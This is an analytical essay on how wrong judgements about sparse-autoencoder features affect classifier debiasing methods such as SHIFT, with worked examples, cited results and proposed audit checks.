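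A guideline also needs separate questions for whether a feature is related to the task and whether the classifier may use it. Wu and colleagues give examples of two kinds of information that a classifier may need to avoid. Hospital details and appointment dates are irrelevant to a diagnosis, while demographic data may be off limits for reasons of fairness, privacy or law. Their judge rates only how relevant a feature is to the task, but a patient's sex can be medically relevant and still be forbidden.

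Mixed features need more precise rules. One possible rule for the biographies is to keep a feature if it helps to tell nurses from professors among people of the same gender. This would keep the clinic feature and remove a simple pronoun feature. It wouldn't settle whether to keep the invented feature that fires on "she" only in nurses' biographies, because that feature separates the professions among women but never fires for men. If the rule required a feature to help among both women and men, the judge would remove this one. But a guideline can cover only the cases someone has thought of, and judges will sometimes meet one that nobody foresaw.

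High agreement under a guideline would show that judges apply it consistently, but not that they or the people the classifier affects think it is right. Designers may not need that endorsement if they have the authority to decide, but they still can't use a high kappa to justify the guideline.

Researchers could test whether guidelines help by randomly assigning judges to two groups, giving one a written guideline and the other only the task's name. Both groups would judge the same features, and the researchers would report agreement separately for clear and mixed features. If the guideline raised agreement only on pronouns and job titles, where most judges would have agreed anyway, it would have helped little with the features that are hard to judge.

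## What does a wrong judgement cost, and how can it be caught?

The harm from a wrong judgement depends mainly on what the other features encode and on whether anyone retrains the classifier afterwards. A two-feature classifier is enough to show why.

### Two features and four groups

Suppose a classifier gives each biography the score

score = 1.0 × hospital words + 1.5 × female pronouns

and predicts "nurse" if the score is above 0.75. Each term is 1 if the biography contains such words and 0 if it doesn't. Every nurse's biography mentions a hospital and no professor's does, and only women's biographies contain female pronouns. The table gives each group's score, followed by the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set (all four groups in equal numbers) and on an ambiguous set (only female nurses and male professors).

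| Features removed | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female professors | Male professors | Balanced set | Ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 (wrong) | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Pronouns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital words | 1.5 | 0 (wrong) | 1.5 (wrong) | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The judge should remove the pronoun feature and keep the hospital feature. If the judge removes neither, it has missed a cue, and the classifier mislabels every female professor. Removing both is a wrongful removal, and the classifier calls everyone a professor. If the judge removes only the hospital feature, accuracy is again 50 per cent, but the classifier now sorts people purely by gender.

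Someone using SHIFT without balanced data can see only the last column, which shows a problem only when both features have been removed. Removing the hospital feature alone looks exactly as good there as removing the pronoun feature alone.

### What retraining can and can't repair

Retraining uses the ambiguous set, so it has the same limitation. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for clinical duties, which fires on words like "patients" in every nurse's biography, and the original classifier gave it a weight of zero.

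If the judge removed both the pronoun and the hospital features, retraining can use only the clinical feature. It raises that feature's weight until nurses and professors are well separated again and all four groups get the right label. The wrongful removal lowered the score by 50 points before retraining, but retraining recovered the whole loss. This would not have been possible without the clinical feature or another like it.

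If the judge removes the hospital feature but keeps the pronouns, the gap between nurses and professors in the ambiguous set shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. Pronouns and clinical words appear in the same training biographies, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, raises both weights equally. It adds 0.5 to each to restore the gap of 2.5, which raises the pronoun weight from 1.5 to 2.0 and the clinical weight from 0 to 0.5. Female professors now score 2.0 and male nurses 0.5, so both groups still get the wrong label. The classifier relies on pronouns more than before, even though clinical words were available as a legitimate feature.

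An experiment on the real biographies in *Decoding Dark Matter* came close to this second case. To see what happens when a dictionary lacks features that matter for the task, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut the Pythia-70M dictionaries from 32,768 features to the first 4,096. They then ablated the features that contributed most to gender accuracy and retrained the classifier. They also repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the small dictionaries on 8 million tokens from The Pile, retrieved using five of the biographies as examples.

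| Dictionary | Step | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down | Ablation | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Cut down | Ablation and retraining | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Cut down, then specialised | Ablation | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Cut down, then specialised | Ablation and retraining | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

With the cut-down dictionary, the gap between people the gender cue helps and people it hurts was 36 points after ablation and 38 after retraining. The worst group did improve, possibly because retraining reset the threshold. With the specialised dictionary, ablation removed most of the cue and retraining restored the lost accuracy.

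Muhamed and colleagues chose the features using gender labels, so a judge's mistake did not cause the first result. The small dictionary probably had too few features for gender, leaving much of the cue in the error term, which ablation does not affect. High gender accuracy after retraining can therefore mean either that the judge missed a cue or that the dictionary never represented it.

A second dictionary might fill such a gap, since earlier work found that a single SAE captures only some of the features in a model's activations. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) build on that work in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* and report that combining several SAEs can remove spurious correlations better than using one. But combining SAEs also joins their lists of features, so a human judge would have more to read, including near-duplicates when the SAEs differ only in their random starting weights.

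Ablation can still work when many gender features are missed. On Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent by ablating gender features everywhere from the embedding to layer 4, and to 81 per cent by ablating only those in layers 3 and 4. Keeping every gender feature in the embedding and the first three layers therefore lowered accuracy by seven points, presumably because much of the same information passes through the later layers. The classifier was not retrained after these ablations, and retraining could have increased its use of the remaining gender information.

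### How much does the model judge change the result?

In the same work, Karvonen and colleagues compared results with and without their model judge. They score each SAE by how much of the possible repair it achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

Each A is a classifier's accuracy on the desired label. The three classifiers are the edited one, the original, and one trained directly on that label. For example, the human-judged experiment on Pythia-70M would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Across SAEs, the scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81.

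This is good evidence that the judge can be left out when ranking SAEs, but not that its individual verdicts are right. Suppose three SAEs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 without a judge, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with one. The correlation is 1, even though every result is worse with the judge. A judge that approved every feature would also produce a correlation of 1. The SAEs in the comparison differ in design and sparsity, which affect the score with or without a judge, so the ranking can stay stable even if many verdicts are wrong.

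The judge may also have had little to filter. When the researchers selected features using labels for the unwanted cue, the judge found most of them interpretable.

The judge did matter in one case. The researchers also ran a test called Targeted Probe Perturbation, which ablates the features for one class and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.88, but without the judge, an SAE with random weights and no training did fairly well. The researchers think this is because it had about 9,000 features active at once, in a model whose activations have only 2,304 entries. Once training had made the SAE sparser, the results with and without the judge began to agree. A judge can therefore help to identify a dictionary whose features mean nothing, which is easier than deciding whether a meaningful feature belongs to the task.

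### Choosing features without a judge

Karvonen and colleagues say that before they dropped the judge from *SAEBench*, both people and a language model had confirmed that features chosen by attribution were interpretable and matched the intended concepts. They give no further details, such as how many features people looked at or how often they found a mismatch.

Dropping the judge to save cost makes sense for a benchmark. *SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs and eight pairs of classes, so judging 50 features for each combination could take up to 80,000 verdicts. Someone repairing one classifier may have only a few dozen features to judge. *SAEBench* also drops the judge to avoid bias, which is a concern in both cases because one consistent misreading could leave the same cue in every classifier.

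*SAEBench* also suggests that larger dictionaries make missed cues more likely. For most SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, ablating a fixed number of features removed less of the unwanted correlation as the dictionary grew, and this held for numbers from 5 to 500. The researchers suspect that larger dictionaries spread a concept over more features, all of which must be found for zero-ablation to remove the concept completely. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size. Chanin's doubts about this benchmark apply to these results too, particularly those with 500 features.

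Muhamed and colleagues replaced the human judge with the feature skyline. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 features and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on labelled development data. They report that, with full-sized dictionaries, specialisation raised profession accuracy from 88.5 to 90.2 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent.

In that comparison, the ordinary dictionary's results are identical to Marks and colleagues' human-judged results, so they may come from the earlier paper instead of a new run. If so, the comparison changes both the dictionary and the method of choosing features, and some of the gain may come from the labels. The worst-group accuracy of 88.5 is also too high to be consistent with the other accuracies. A profession accuracy of 90.2 and a gender accuracy of 53.4 imply that female professors and male nurses averaged 86.8,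 so the worst group can't have scored higher.

Only a few images may need labels for the cue. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues repaired image classifiers using as few as 25 labelled images from each group. One classifier diagnosed skin tumours and had learned to associate coloured bandages with benign ones, because half of the benign images showed a bandage and almost none of the malignant ones did. The researchers calculated how strongly each SAE feature correlated with bandages and switched off the top 1 per cent, without changing the classifier. In a ResNet50, accuracy on malignant tumours with bandages rose from 33.5 to 74.9 per cent.

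It rose almost as far, to 74.3, with only 50 labelled images, all of benign tumours. Because these images all have the same diagnosis, a feature can't correlate with bandages merely because it responds to malignancy. The equivalent for biographies would be 25 female and 25 male nurses. The ambiguous set has no male nurses, but a team could probably find 25.

The method was weaker with AlexNet, an older network. On a set of bird photographs where the background was the cue, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2 to 41.2 per cent. Retraining the last layer on the same few labels reached 58.4 per cent.

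Ahsan and colleagues also varied the number of features they switched off. With ResNet50 on the bird photographs, accuracy rose sharply at first and then hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of the features were gone. They present this as an advantage because nobody has to find the right number to remove. But it also means that a classifier can stay accurate after a very large number of wrong removals, so high final accuracy is weak evidence that a judge was right about any individual feature. This may not hold for language models, and the researchers removed features in order of their correlation with the cue, not at random.

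All of these methods need labels for the cue, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

### Did good verdicts improve Wu and colleagues' classifiers?

Wu and colleagues used no cue labels and had GPT-4o-mini judge tens of thousands of features. Their classifiers improved on all three tasks. The figures are percentages averaged over six runs. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

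| Method | Toxicity (F1) | Preferred reply (accuracy) | Diagnosis (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 40.8 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| Early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary weight penalty | 42.7 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.8 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Unintended features removed, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Full method, SAE not fine-tuned | 49.5 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Full method | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

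The full method first subtracts the unintended features from each activation, then trains the classifier to minimise

prediction error + β Σ |θ · w_c|

where θ holds the classifier's weights, w_c is the direction of unintended feature c, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every feature that the judge marked as unintended. The penalty discourages the classifier from pointing along any of these directions.

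Removing the features without this penalty did no better than early stopping overall. Wu and colleagues explain that the remaining features can still carry the same information, much as the name "Alice" reveals a job applicant's gender after someone deletes the gender field. The penalty can also act on features the judge missed, if their directions are similar to those of features it caught. For the same reason, it could discourage use of a relevant feature that resembles an unintended one.

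These results would be good evidence for the judge if they depended on which features it marked. But penalising thousands of directions could help a classifier whatever those directions encode. For a random direction of length 1 in a space with D dimensions, |θ · w| averages about

‖θ‖ √(2 / (πD))

Activations in Mistral-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so each random direction adds about 0.0125 ‖θ‖ to the penalty, and 10,000 of them add about 125 ‖θ‖. Such a penalty mostly keeps the weights small, which is a standard way to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Real feature directions aren't random, so this is an extreme case.

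The comparison methods give mixed evidence on this point. Spectral regularisation, which needs no judge, limits how strongly a classifier reacts to small changes in its input. It achieved about 42 per cent of the full method's gain over no regularisation on toxicity, 81 per cent on preferred replies and 36 per cent on diagnosis. But an ordinary penalty on large weights helped much less, which suggests that shrinking the weights doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers tried only three strengths of that penalty, so a stronger one might have done better.

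The experiment lacks a control with random features. The researchers could have penalised the same number of features chosen at random, ideally ones that fire about as often as those the judge marked. If the classifier still did clearly better with the judge's choices, the difference would be due to the verdicts. A stricter test would penalise the features that the judge rated relevant, which should make the classifier worse. The published ablations remove the penalty or the SAE's fine-tuning, but neither replaces the judge's verdicts with different ones.

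Some gains are also more certain than others. On toxicity, the full method beat the best alternative by 5.6 points, with little variation between runs. On diagnosis, it beat the best alternative, label smoothing, by only 3.0 points. Its results there had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the gain is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. None of the three tasks has a measure like gender accuracy in the biographies, so even a clear gain doesn't show which cue the classifier stopped using.

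### Finding wrong verdicts without balanced labels

A team without a labelled balanced set can still look for wrong judgements. The hypothetical examples below show what each check could catch.

A second person can help catch wrong judgements by judging the same features without seeing the first person's verdicts. If each judge misjudges 10 per cent of 67 features, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 12 features. By discussing those 12, they can find about 6 of the first judge's 6.7 expected mistakes. If the same misleading passages cause half of each judge's mistakes, the judges will disagree on fewer than 7 features and find only about half of the first judge's mistakes. Giving the second judge different evidence would therefore help, such as randomly chosen activations from the biographies instead of the strongest ones from web text.

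Judges should also be able to say that they are unsure. The "Cannot Tell" answer that Wu and colleagues allowed covers only features with no clear pattern, and a judge can also understand a feature but be unsure whether it belongs to the task. The team then needs a rule for these features. If q is the probability that a feature encodes the cue, removing it is the better choice when

q > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed cue)

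In the classifier with two features, a wrongful removal loses 50 points and a missed cue loses 25, so the team should remove a feature only if q is above 0.67. If retraining reduces the loss from a wrongful removal to 5 points, the cut-off falls to 0.17. So it makes sense to keep doubtful features if the team won't retrain the classifier, and to remove most of them if it will, provided that enough relevant features remain.

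To test the edited classifier as a whole, the team can write pairs of biographies that differ in only one respect. In a gender pair, only the names and pronouns change, and the two scores should be the same. In a profession pair, the person's gender stays the same but the hospital becomes a university, and the scores should differ. These are the differences for the classifier with two features:

| Features removed | Difference in a gender pair | Difference in a profession pair |
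|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pronouns | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hospital words | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a different pattern, so the team can use the pairs to identify both kinds of error, which they can't do from accuracy on the ambiguous set. They need both kinds of pair, because a classifier that calls everyone a professor passes the gender test. They can make some of the pairs with a few edits to existing biographies, such as swapping the pronouns in a female nurse's biography. However, the team must already suspect that the classifier uses gender. They could also vary other things that shouldn't matter, such as sentence length or the style of the website, but they can't write pairs for a cue nobody has thought of.

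The team can use the same pairs to check single verdicts by ablating one feature at a time and recording how the scores change. Accuracy is too crude for this, because removing either feature alone leaves accuracy on the ambiguous set at 100 per cent. If a feature marked as a gender cue also affects the profession pairs, the judge should look at it again.

Testing features one at a time can miss duplicates, so it also helps to start from the fully edited classifier and restore the removed features one by one. A feature was probably removed wrongly if restoring it widens the gap in the profession pairs but not in the gender pairs. With 55 removed features, this would take only 55 more runs over a small set of texts.

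Features that rarely fire are hard to measure on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues calculate that, for a feature that fires in 1 per cent of texts, it takes about 38,400 texts to estimate its average strength when active, to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Only about 384 of those would activate the feature, so it is more efficient to search for such texts first.

When a model has judged tens of thousands of features, nobody can check them all, but a person can audit a random sample. Suppose the team expects about 5 per cent of the verdicts to be wrong and wants to know the true rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of verdicts to check is

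n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457

If the auditor finds 23 mistakes in 457 verdicts, the error rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. For the roughly 53,000 features in the toxicity experiment, that would mean between 1,600 and 3,700 wrong verdicts, of which the audit would have corrected only 23.

If the judge kept only a tenth of the features, a simple random sample would contain about 46 kept features, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses a cue. The team could instead sample kept and removed features separately. Most features in a simple random sample would also have little influence on the classifier, so it may be better to give features with high attribution scores a greater chance of selection and weight the results to correct for this.

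The auditor needs better evidence than the judge had, such as a wider range of passages and the results of the paired tests. Otherwise the auditor may repeat the judge's mistakes and report an error rate that is too low. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt to fix the mistakes they found, they need a new sample to measure the new error rate.
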